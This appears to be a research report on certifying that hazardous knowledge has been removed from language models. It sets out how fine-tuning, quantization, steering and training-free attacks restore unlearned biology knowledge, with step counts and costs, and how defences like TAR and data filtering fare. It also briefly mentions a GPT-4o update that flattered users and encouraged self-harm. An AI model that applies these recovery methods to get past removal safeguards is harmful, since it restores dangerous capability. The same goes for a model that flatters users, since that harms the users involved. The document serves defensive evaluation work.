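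Google Cloud had much higher limits in December 2025. Customers could tune Gemini models on up to 10 million text examples of up to 131,072 tokens each, in a file of up to 1 GB. They could choose an adapter size of up to 16, or 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* listed the same data limits in August 2026. In September 2026 or soon after, Google also began to preview fine-tuning with a customer's own grading program in its web console, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

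Fireworks AI, which mostly serves open-weight models, limits the number of training examples multiplied by the number of passes to 3 million. Such a limit protects little when the model is open, because the customer can download the weights and train them elsewhere.

The providers present these figures as technical limits on datasets and jobs. Nothing suggests that they chose the limits with removed knowledge in mind, and they can change them at any time. An issuer would need the provider to commit to a limit for as long as the certificate is valid.

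### From limits to an attack budget

The number of training steps in a job follows from the number of examples $N$, the number of passes $E$ and the batch size $b$:

$$S = E \times \left\lceil \frac{N}{b} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, since a partly filled last batch still takes a step. Suppose a provider accepts 50,000 examples and three passes, and trains in batches of 32. One pass takes 1,563 steps, and all three take 4,689. At Fireworks AI's limit of 3 million examples, with its default batch size of 32, one pass takes 93,750 steps.

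If examples have 2,000 characters each, a training file reaches the 1 GB size limit long before it reaches Google's limit of 10 million examples. The file holds about 500,000 examples of that length, and one pass over them in batches of 32 takes 15,625 steps. To fit 10 million examples in the file, they would have to average about 100 characters or fewer.

Steps alone are a poor unit for the budget because their number depends on the batch size. If the customer in the first example reduces the batch size from 32 to 1, three passes over the same data take 150,000 steps, but the number of examples processed, $N \times E$, stays at 150,000. A usable budget would therefore state the examples processed, the steps, the highest learning rate, the adapter size and the permitted training methods.

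An auditor who knows the learning rate can also estimate how far a job could move the weights. Under Adam, a common training rule, a typical step changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so 4,689 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 could move a weight by about 0.047. This is only a rough ceiling, because successive changes often cancel out.

Customers can train a model for more steps than one job allows by running several jobs in sequence. OpenAI accepts a previously tuned model as the starting point for a new job, and Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes the same option. Ten consecutive jobs, each at the first example's limit of 4,689 steps, come to 46,890 steps. Google's default quota guarantees a project only one job at a time, which slows training but doesn't limit the total. If each job took six hours, a customer could run 28 in a week,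 or about 131,000 steps.

A customer can also increase the training budget by using several accounts. Each account trains its own copy of the model, so training does not accumulate across accounts, but the customer can try different data on each copy and keep the best result. With $A$ accounts that each run $J$ jobs of $S$ steps in a row, the longest chain has $J \times S$ steps and the total is $A \times J \times S$. The certificate has to state both numbers. A provider can enforce a limit on chain length by recording which model each tuned model came from, but it can enforce a limit on the total only if it knows which accounts belong to the same customer.

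### How little training it takes

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues tested how many examples it takes to undo removal from Zephyr-7B. They trained adapters for three treated versions of the model, using ten examples from the retain set, which covers harmless biology. The versions had been treated with RMU, NPO and, for comparison, DPO, a form of safety training that taught the model to decline questions on the topic.

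| Method | Untreated | After treatment | After 10 examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Łucki and colleagues call the retain-set examples unrelated because the set by definition excludes the hazardous material, but the examples are still about biology. After training on 1,000 of them, all three models recovered completely. Training on five examples from the forget set brought the RMU model to 62.4%. All this training used adapters, so restricting customers to adapters would not have protected these models.

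Ten examples is also the smallest job that OpenAI accepts. A provider can't prevent the attack by lowering its limits, because a service that refused ten examples would be useless. OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500, so normal customers use more data than the attack did.

Łucki and colleagues had full access to the weights. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who, like a fine-tuning customer, has access only through an interface. They call their attack benign relearning because the training text is public and only loosely related to the removed topic. After training on public medical articles, an unlearned model again gave out knowledge about biological weapons.

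More recent work has found similar results for ordinary unlearning methods. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) trained three treated versions of Zephyr-7B for 200 steps in batches of eight, this time changing all the weights. They used three sets of text: Wikipedia articles, harmless papers on virology and other biology, and a small part of the forget set. The models regained nearly all of their score on the biology questions. Training on Wikipedia articles alone was enough for the models treated with RMU and ELM. The researchers' own method, K-FADE, held up better against Wikipedia but not against biology papers.

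Fan, Wang and colleagues (first version 2025, revised for a February 2027 conference) compared the effects of related and unrelated training more systematically in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then trained each resulting model in two ways. The first was relearning on the forget set, and the second was ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, on judging whether film reviews are positive, or on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

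Relearning did more damage, although it used a twentieth of the examples. Both kinds of training raised the models' multiple-choice scores and led the models to give more correct answers in their own words.

| Training | Steps | Batch size | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, relearning | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| McKinney and colleagues, each set of text | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Fan and colleagues, unrelated tasks | 250 | 32 | 8,000 |
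| One job at the 50,000-example limit | 4,689 | 32 | 150,000 |
| One job at Fireworks AI's limit | 93,750 | 32 | 3,000,000 |

The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of training, so an auditor who tried only one kind could easily rank them wrongly. NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff generally resisted relearning better than RMU, but RMU did better than NPO on multiple-choice questions after unrelated training. Part of NPO's resistance may be due to damage, since it scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for RMU, and its written answers were often gibberish. Methods designed to withstand further training mostly did better on both tests.

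The auditor's choice of harmless text also matters. RMU held up fairly well when Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, including one on film reviews, but McKinney and colleagues undid it completely by fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The studies also differ in base model, number of steps and learning rate, so the text may not fully explain the gap. Wikipedia may have been more effective because it covers far more subjects than film reviews do, some of them close to the removed topic.

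Fan and colleagues also attacked the 12 models with prompts. Resistance to these attacks correlated more strongly with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated training. Che and colleagues had found the opposite, using more models and more kinds of prompt attack, so their result probably deserves more weight. An auditor who wants to infer resistance to prompt attacks from fine-tuning tests should still test both relearning and unrelated training.

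Like the prompt studies, these experiments used small open models from 2023 and 2024, so they are only indirect evidence about commercial services, whose training settings and checks may differ.

### Uncovering and teaching

For the smallest attacks, it is easy to tell knowledge that fine-tuning uncovered from knowledge it taught. In Łucki and colleagues' test, the RMU model gained 31.7 percentage points, or about 400 of the 1,273 biology questions, after fine-tuning on ten examples of harmless biology. Those examples can't have contained the answers to 400 questions on hazardous biology, so nearly all of that knowledge was already in the weights.

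Larger fine-tuning jobs and training text on the forbidden topic make it harder to tell whether a model has recovered removed knowledge or learned it from the new text. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test for this case. The removed facts are divided into two groups, chosen so that knowing the first group does not help anyone guess the second. The unlearned model is then trained on the first group and tested on the second. Any gain on the second group must come from knowledge that the weights still held.

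Training on the first group recovered 88% of the model's pre-unlearning accuracy. Deeb and Roger also found that removal can look more robust when the model learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning than when it learned them in its original training. This is a reason to discount results from TOFU, because a model can learn about its invented authors only through fine-tuning, while the knowledge a certificate covers usually comes from the original training.

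An auditor can run such a split test on a fine-tuning service without building a baseline model that was never taught the knowledge, which would be expensive for a large model. But the test detects only suppressed knowledge, while the certificate also covers knowledge that the fine-tuning job taught.

No removal method can prevent that. If a service accepts 50,000 papers on a hazardous topic, even a model that never saw the topic will learn a good deal from them. A certificate with a fixed threshold would then fail every model, however thorough the removal. This resembles the user who pastes a hazardous paper into a prompt, and the issuer has similar options. It can rule such papers out of the permitted operations, which makes the certificate depend on the provider's screening. Or it can compare the treated model $M$ with a never-taught baseline $M_0$ after the same training on data $D$:

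$$\Delta(D) = s_T\big(\mathrm{Tune}(M, D)\big) - s_T\big(\mathrm{Tune}(M_0, D)\big)$$

Suppose a fine-tuning job raises the treated model's score from 30% to 60% and the baseline's from 28% to 40%. The baseline's gain suggests that the job taught about 12 points. The final 20-point gap between the models comes from the treated model's earlier training on the topic. A certificate that limits $\Delta(D)$ tells a regulator something about the removal, but it still allows the customer to obtain a model that scores 40%.

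### Removing the knowledge again after each job

The experiments above all trained the model after removal. If the provider instead removes the knowledge after the customer's training, as Li and colleagues suggested for RMU, the customer can only send prompts to the resulting model.

The provider could rerun the whole unlearning method after every fine-tuning job. This need not take much compute. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, each method ran for 125 steps in batches of four, which is less training than many customers would ask for. But the retain set would probably not include the customer's task, so rerunning the method might undo some of the customer's fine-tuning.

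McKinney and colleagues propose something cheaper. The provider computes the change to the weights once, stores it, and adds it to each tuned model:

$$w_{\text{served}} = w_{\text{tuned}} + (w_{\text{unlearned}} - w_{\text{original}})$$

This takes one addition per weight and no further training. Whether it works depends on how well the stored change fits a model whose weights are now different. The researchers found large differences between methods.

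Their own method, K-FADE, chooses the change so as to disturb ordinary text as little as possible. Let $g$ be the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly makes the forget set less probable. Let $G$ be a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's outputs on the retain set are to its weights, so that a small change $\delta$ alters those outputs by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} G \delta$. For a given amount of disturbance, the most effective change is proportional to

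$$\delta \propto G^{-1} g .$$

In a model with only two weights that matter equally for the forget set, $g = (1, 1)$. If ordinary text is 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, then $G^{-1}g = (0.01, 1)$, and nearly all the change goes into the second weight. For a real model, $G$ would have as many rows as the model has weights, which is far too many to store. K-FADE uses an approximation that needs only about as much memory as the model itself, and takes a few such steps in a row.

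On Zephyr-7B, eight steps lowered the biology score from 64.3% to 30.1% and the cybersecurity score from 44.7% to 27.7%, while MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU and ELM lowered scores on the hazardous questions about as much but changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions more.

After the fine-tuning attacks had restored the biology score, McKinney and colleagues added the stored changes. The K-FADE change lowered the score again, even for a model that had trained on part of the forget set, and worked considerably better than the stored changes from RMU and ELM. The researchers claim only that this recovers some of the unlearning. That may not be enough for an issuer with a threshold of 35%, so each service would have to be measured.

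### What the certificate then covers

If the provider always removes the knowledge last, the object of the certificate is a pipeline and not a fixed set of weights. Let $\mathcal{D}(B)$ be all the training data and settings that fit the budget, and let $\mathcal{P}(n)$ be all ways of using $n$ prompts per question. The claim becomes

$$\max_{D \in \mathcal{D}(B)} \; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(n)} \; s_T\Big(p\big(\mathrm{Remove}(\mathrm{Tune}(M, D))\big)\Big) \le \tau .$$

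Customers of a fine-tuning service train a model and then prompt it, so every model the service could produce must meet the standard for a closed model. As with a closed model, suppression can be enough, provided that the provider repeats the removal whenever a customer trains the model again.

The ten-example attack no longer refutes the certificate by itself, because the provider treats the model again before anyone can use it. But the auditor has to consider prompts for a very large family of models instead of one, and a customer may choose the training and the prompts to work together. McKinney and colleagues tested only the mildest attack that the formula covers, by measuring how accurately the repaired models answered the test questions. An auditor would also want to run prompt attacks on the repaired models and let the attacker design the training with the repair in mind.

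A certificate for the pipeline must also cover details that a certificate for weights need not, such as checkpoints. OpenAI saves a copy of the model from each of the last three passes of a fine-tuning job, and customers can use these checkpoints like the final model. The provider would have to repair every checkpoint, because one unrepaired copy would give the customer access to everything the training had uncovered.

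When jobs are chained, the provider might add the stored change after the first job, train the repaired model further and add the change again. The weights would then contain it twice. K-FADE's calculation assumes small changes, so repeated additions might damage the model's general ability. The provider could avoid this by keeping an untreated copy of each customer's model, training only that copy and adding the change once to each version it serves. The untreated copies would still hold the knowledge, so the certificate would depend on the provider never serving one by mistake.

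An auditor of such a service therefore has to inspect how the provider runs it as well as what the model answers. The auditor can submit fine-tuning jobs as an ordinary customer would, and then attack the resulting models. These jobs should cover the smallest and largest sizes allowed, and train on harmless general text, neighbouring science and the hazardous topic. The auditor should repeat some of them without notice, because a provider can skip a repair step at any time after the certificate is signed.

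### What screening and final checks can add

For the methods tested so far, screening what customers upload can't prevent recovery of the removed knowledge, because harmless text is enough to restore it. Even a perfect filter would accept a Wikipedia article or an ordinary biology paper, and rejecting such text would turn away a large share of honest customers. Research has also shown that determined customers can get harmful training past a provider's screening.

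Checks on the finished model are more promising because they do not depend on what the training data looked like, but they have to test for the removed knowledge. None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* covers scientific knowledge that could help with weapons. The nearest is "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts. WMDP-style questions read like a science examination, so a model that had recovered the answers might well pass OpenAI's checks. A provider could add a test of the removed knowledge and block any model that scores above the threshold, but like any prompt test, it could miss knowledge that other prompts would elicit.

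Screening customers' uploads is still useful against attempts to teach the model hazardous knowledge. Re-applied removal deals mainly with knowledge that was in the weights before fine-tuning. It also lowered the score of a model that had trained on a small part of the forget set, but nobody has shown that it would do so after training on tens of thousands of hazardous papers. Uploads that large are easier to notice than ten harmless examples, and limiting them reduces how much a customer can teach the model, even if some of the material gets through.

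Combining the filter with the removal step is hardest on customers with a legitimate interest in the topic. A vaccine company that fine-tunes a model on its own virology papers may find that the filter rejects them, or that the removal step erases part of what the model learned from them. McKinney and colleagues found that K-FADE changed the model most on texts about virology, cell biology and genetics, where it sometimes produced gibberish. The provider could verify such customers' identities and exempt them from the removal step, but the certificate would then have to exclude their models.

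## Open weights: robustness to arbitrary modification

Taken literally, a removal certificate for open weights must cover every change that anyone could make to a downloaded model, with any amount of resources. No model can meet that standard, because someone with text on the forbidden topic and enough computing power can teach it to the model, whether or not the model ever knew it. They could even replace all the weights with those of another model that has the knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

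With open weights, removal also has to work without the provider's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't recall the model if the certificate turns out to be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues were writing.

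### Two readings that a model could meet

A workable standard has to say how much a recovery attack costs. Let $c(a)$ be the cost of attack $a$, and let $C(M,\tau)$ be the cost of the cheapest attack that brings model $M$ above the threshold $\tau$:

$$C(M,\tau) = \min_{a}\,\{\, c(a) \;:\; s_T(a(M)) > \tau \,\}$$

Under one reading, the standard sets a minimum recovery cost $B$ and requires $C(M,\tau) > B$. This is the ordinary certificate with every operation permitted and a finite budget. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that household safes are certified this way. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

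The other reading compares the model with a never-taught baseline $M_0$ of the same size and general ability:

$$\rho = \frac{C(M,\tau)}{C(M_0,\tau)}$$

If $\rho$ is close to 0, an attacker can recover the knowledge with much less work than teaching it from nothing. The work is about the same when $\rho$ is close to 1, and an issuer might require at least 0.9. The attacker must be free to choose the best attack on each model separately. Harmless text can bring back suppressed knowledge but can't teach the baseline something it never learned, so using the same text for both could hide the difference.

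Both readings are hard to measure because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the effort recovery takes, since an easier attack may exist. The measured numerator and denominator of $\rho$ are both upper bounds, so the measured ratio may be too high or too low.

### Changes other than fine-tuning

Researchers mostly test fine-tuning, but someone with the weights can change a model in other ways:

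- quantization compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits;
- pruning deletes some of the weights;
- merging combines the weights with those of another model of the same design;
- steering alters the model's activations while it runs;
- distillation trains the model on the outputs of another model.

Merging and distillation can bring in knowledge from outside. If the other model knows the forbidden topic, distillation teaches it, and this should take about as much training on a model after thorough removal as on the never-taught baseline. Quantization, pruning and steering add hardly any information, so whatever they recover must have been in the weights already. Łucki and co-authors used a form of steering, an intervention on activations, to restore an RMU model's full biology score.

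Quantization is the most awkward of these modifications for an issuer, because people do it for ordinary reasons. Suppose a storage format allows only multiples of 0.1. If a weight was 0.31 before unlearning and is 0.33 after it, both versions become 0.3, and quantization has erased the change. Unlearning methods that try to preserve general ability are vulnerable to this because they tend to make small changes. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested such methods on removing knowledge of news articles and books. The treated models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, and 83% after quantization to four bits per weight.

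A budget counted in training steps doesn't limit quantization, pruning, merging or steering, because none of them involves training. An issuer who certifies open weights would do better to set the budget in computation, working time or money. The auditor should test the common compressed versions of a model before more elaborate modifications, since most users may never run the original.

### Defences that train against the attack

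Some developers of removal methods have tried to make the removal itself resist further training. The best known attempt is TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), from 2024. TAR first unlearns the topic in much the same way as RMU. It then runs simulated fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the released weights so that the model still does badly on the topic after each attack. With the forget loss $F$ and the retain loss $R$ of ordinary unlearning, this second stage looks for

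$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[F(a(w))\big] + \gamma R(w),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the collection of attacks that the developer simulates. Ordinary unlearning minimises $F(w)$, the loss before any attack.

TAR's designers tested it against 28 attacks, most of them fine-tuning with different settings, and reported that it withstood fine-tuning of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues reran three of these attacks on the published model with the designers' code, using 1,000 steps and 32 or 64 examples per step. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. They found that changing the seed could be enough to make the defence fail within 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number it was reported to withstand.

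Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, an earlier defence against harmful requests. Its designers had always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, at two of the learning rates the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as it had been without the defence. The designers' figures fell within the range of the reruns, so they had reported their result correctly, but it came from only one ordering of the examples.

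An attacker can repeat a failed attack on a fresh copy of the weights. If a run takes $c$ hours and succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $c/p$ hours on average. An attack that works one time in five takes five runs on average, which is only five hours if each run takes an hour. An auditor who reports the average score over several runs would hide this risk, because the certificate concerns the best result an attacker can get.

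Changing the training software, the settings or the wording of the test questions could also alter the results drastically. Qi and colleagues do not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible, and they allow that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases. They advise making narrower claims and testing them more rigorously. For an open-weight certificate, this means naming the attacks it covers and acknowledging that it provides little evidence about others.

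Attackers can also avoid training altogether. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, a defence that is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an attack without any training raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0–2% to 73–96% with SEAM and from 4–29% to 26–62% with TAR, depending on the test.

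These figures measure a model's willingness to answer and give little information about whether knowledge was removed. Kuo and colleagues trained the refusal version of TAR, for which its designers had claimed only a marginal effect. They also counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it. TAR helped on their tests, since the same attack got the unprotected model to answer at least 85% of the requests. The result matters for certification mainly because the attack would have used none of a budget counted in training steps.

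An attacker can also fine-tune for longer. *A Few Steps Further*, a paper from May 2026, is about why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training. One likely reason in TAR's case is that the model is trained only against short simulated attacks, so the defence may not hold against longer ones. In Kuo and colleagues' version, the simulated attacks lasted between 4 and 16 steps.

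### Leaving the topic out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo existing techniques. They tried data filtering instead, and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

The filter had two stages. It first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms that another language model had drawn from papers on hazardous biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. The strong version discarded all the others, 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. In the weak version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final part, and only 4.96% of the documents in that part were discarded. Even when the classifier was used throughout, filtering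 took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The list of terms caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but more than half of what it flagged in the broader of two such sets was harmless. General ability still suffered little.

| Training data | WMDP biology, all questions | Without guessable questions | Each answer scored alone | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
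| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored about 40% on the full test, though they had hardly seen the topic in training. A model can beat guessing on that test without knowing the material, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together and the scorer measures the probability the model assigns to each one. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. An issuer who set a threshold of 35% on the full test would therefore fail the filtered models for a score that doesn't show knowledge of the material.

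The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers that WMDP's makers had assembled for unlearning. They went through the papers twice, in batches of 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, for a total of 305 million tokens, or about 9,300 steps, which the paper rounds to 10,000. They ran the attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with adapters.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal values when it processes hazardous text. Che and co-authors had found this method, which they called representation rerouting, to be the best overall in their tests. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models treated with such methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not raise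 the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

This is the best evidence so far that a removal method can come close to $\rho = 1$, because a well-filtered model is itself a never-taught baseline. It also gives a rough ratio for the other methods. If the filtered model takes more than ten times as much training as the treated models to reach a given score, $\rho$ for the treated models is below 0.1.

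The evidence has some gaps. The paper reports the average of the four attacks, while a certificate depends on the most successful one. It covers small models that were not trained as assistants, and a later result on rescaling the weights casts doubt on how slow the recovery is. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but less well for niche topics, and that it was ineffective in an experiment with gpt-oss. The topic a certificate names may therefore matter as much as the removal method.

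The public claims for the study went further than the experiment. In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. The paper is more careful and says that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, since anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage more. The attack processed about 149,000 passages, about as many as three passes over 50,000 examples, which is an ordinary job for a large fine-tuning customer. A customer without the weights might therefore also be able to run the longest attack that the filtered models are known to have withstood.

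The filtered models could still use hazardous text in a prompt. They did well on 1,000 questions that a language model had written from summaries of hazardous papers when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it interferes with how the model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

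The research group EleutherAI, which led the study with the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post about the paper, that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only if users reach the model solely through interfaces that the developer monitors. This conclusion supports grading certificates by access.

### What the attack costs

The attack on the filtered models was cheap. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the total is

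$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 8.3 operations per weight when they trained their models, because they saved memory by repeating some calculations, which would bring the total to about $1.75 \times 10^{19}$. Their H100 processors managed $5.58 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. At that speed, one processor would finish the attack in just under nine hours.

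The researchers needed about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. This was more than estimated, probably because a short fine-tuning run uses the hardware less efficiently than a large training run. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour, the attack cost $102, compared with an estimated $26. Originally training one of the models took about 15,600 processor-hours, so the attack took about 0.2% of that time.

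For a model a hundred times as large, the same attack would take about 3,400 processor-hours and cost around $10,000. These estimates may be too high, because larger models often learn more from each document and adapters can make training cheaper. Even at $10,000, the cost of computation alone would not stop a well-funded attacker.

The training text may cost an attacker far more. O'Brien and colleagues infer from the cost of making WMDP that a good collection of documents could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. They expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless papers in WMDP, but note that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a collection relates to the result. If they are right, most of the protection from filtering comes from the scarcity of the text.

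### An attacker who already has the papers

The two readings of the standard give different answers when the attacker already has the text. Suppose that collecting the papers costs $50,000 and that teaching them to a model that has never seen them takes $100 of computation. A second model, whose training data was imperfectly filtered, needs only 60% of the papers and 60% of the training. A third only suppresses its knowledge of the topic, and $10 of training on harmless text restores it. These figures are all invented, though the $50,000 and $100 are of the size just discussed.

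| Model | Cost to an attacker without the papers | Cost to an attacker with the papers | $\rho$ without the papers | $\rho$ with the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | $50,100 | $100 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky filter | $30,060 | $60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Suppressed | $10 | $10 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

If the issuer requires a minimum cost of $10,000, the first two models pass when the attacker has to collect the papers. If the attacker already has them, every model fails, including the one that was never trained on the topic. If the issuer instead requires $\rho$ to be at least 0.9, only that model passes, whether or not the attacker already has the papers.

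The ratio of the cost of restoring the knowledge to the cost of teaching it to a model that never had it seems a better test of removal than the minimum cost alone. A developer can't do more than leave the topic out of training, so it would be odd to refuse a removal certificate to a model that was never taught it. But a regulator who wants to know whether the release is safe needs the minimum cost, because an attacker with the papers can turn even the never-taught model into an expert on them for $100, and the ratio doesn't reflect that amount.

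How bad that is depends on what the attacker gains. Someone who already has the textbook gains only the model's explanation and reasoning, as does a user who pastes a paper into a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that models with web search offer limited extra help because a person could use the search tool directly. This is less reassuring when the attacker has thousands of papers and no training in biology, since a model that has learned them all may save years of study.

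A very capable model can also pass on the ratio $\rho$ but fail because the removed knowledge takes too few resources to recover. Suppose the model knows so much general biology that a hundred papers are enough to teach it the topic. A version of the model that was never taught the topic would learn it just as quickly, so $\rho$ is 1, but anyone could recover the knowledge with little effort. Small experimental models don't show this problem, and it may grow as models improve. Casper and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether larger models that learn from less data will need more extensive filtering.

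The minimum cost also has a weakness, because only one person has to pay it. Whoever recovers the knowledge can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. People already do this with other safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. An issuer should therefore base the budget on the best-equipped person who is likely to try, rather than on what would discourage most users. A budget fixed in dollars will also buy more computation each year, while the downloaded weights stay the same.

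Neither reading can replace the other, so an issuer could report one figure for an attacker who has the papers and another for an attacker who doesn't, and let the regulator decide how likely each attacker is. The never-taught baseline is the expensive part, since building one for a large model means repeating its training. A developer who filtered the data from the start needs the baseline less, because the model should already behave like it. The auditor would then have to check that the filter worked, for example with Deeb and Roger's split test.

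### Making a model harder to teach

In principle $\rho$ could exceed 1 if a developer made the model resist learning the topic. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by adding false documents about hazardous biology to the training data. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real facts during an attack, but they found no convincing evidence that adding the false documents improved on filtering alone. The documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead, perhaps because they taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

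A method called gradient sealing tries to block the learning itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, start from what happens in one small step of an attacker's training. Let $w$ be the weights, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g$ the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is the direction that training follows in reverse. If $s(w)$ is a smooth stand-in for the score on the topic, then

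$$s(w - \eta g) - s(w) \;\approx\; -\eta\, \nabla s(w) \cdot g \;\le\; \eta L \,\lVert g_S \rVert .$$

Here $g_S$ is the part of the gradient that lies in directions relevant to the topic, and $L$ limits how quickly the score can change. The current score $s(w)$ does not appear in the bound, so two models can give identical answers and still learn the topic at very different speeds, and ordinary unlearning controls only the answers.

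One experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that had not been trained on the facts about 20 invented authors from TOFU. The researchers applied existing unlearning methods using some of those facts, then trained the treated models on others. A score from 0 to 1, measuring how easily someone can extract the answers, rose from 0.112 to 0.326 for NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 for RMU. Because the model had no prior knowledge of the authors, these results show that the methods did not prevent it from being taught new facts.

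Many units inside a model barely respond when their input is strongly negative, and gradient sealing uses this. A small change to such an input has almost no effect on the unit's output, so training gets almost no signal about how to adjust the weights that produce that input. The method briefly trains a throwaway copy of the model on the topic to see which units respond most. In the original model, it then pushes the inputs of those units far below zero whenever the model processes text on the topic.

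The researchers report that this resists later training better than existing unlearning methods on both WMDP and TOFU. However, a preliminary experiment suggests limits. When they completely blocked the training signal in the most responsive tenth of the channels in each layer, the model's gain from training fell by only 24%, and the rest of the learning happened elsewhere in the model. The mathematics also covers only one small training step, while a real attack may take thousands, and someone who holds the weights can look for ways to reopen the sealed units. A certificate for arbitrary modification would therefore have to cover attacks designed to get past the sealing.

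Their definition of a successful attack also requires the attacked model to score above one threshold on the forbidden topic and above another on ordinary tasks. This requirement would be useful in a certificate. Without the threshold on ordinary tasks, an attacker could "succeed" by ruining the model until it did little more than repeat the training text. But that threshold should be low, because someone who wants help with a weapon may not care how well the model does unrelated tasks.

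Even if a developer achieved a $\rho$ well above 1, an attacker could teach the removed knowledge to a different open model instead. This limits what any single certificate can achieve, and it underlies the objection that regulators should consider only what a release adds to the models already available.

### Testing the model after the attack

OpenAI took a different approach before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company acted as the attacker, fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing. The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly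 more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance much beyond them.

This test estimates $s_T(a(M))$, the score after an attack, and compares it with the level of danger the company considers acceptable. It does not depend on removal, so a model could pass because someone removed the knowledge or because it was never capable enough to be dangerous. The second reason becomes less likely as open models improve. The test also avoids the problem with the ratio, since a model that anyone could quickly teach the topic would fail.

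A certificate based on test attacks depends on how good the attackers were. A developer's own staff are strong attackers because they know the model well and have plenty of computing power, but they also have a stake in the result. An independent auditor would have to repeat the attacks with comparable resources, or at least choose some of them, and would need to know what the developer removed and how. Casper and colleagues complain that the documents published with models often omit basic facts such as how much data the developer filtered out.

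## Whether slow recovery can be proved

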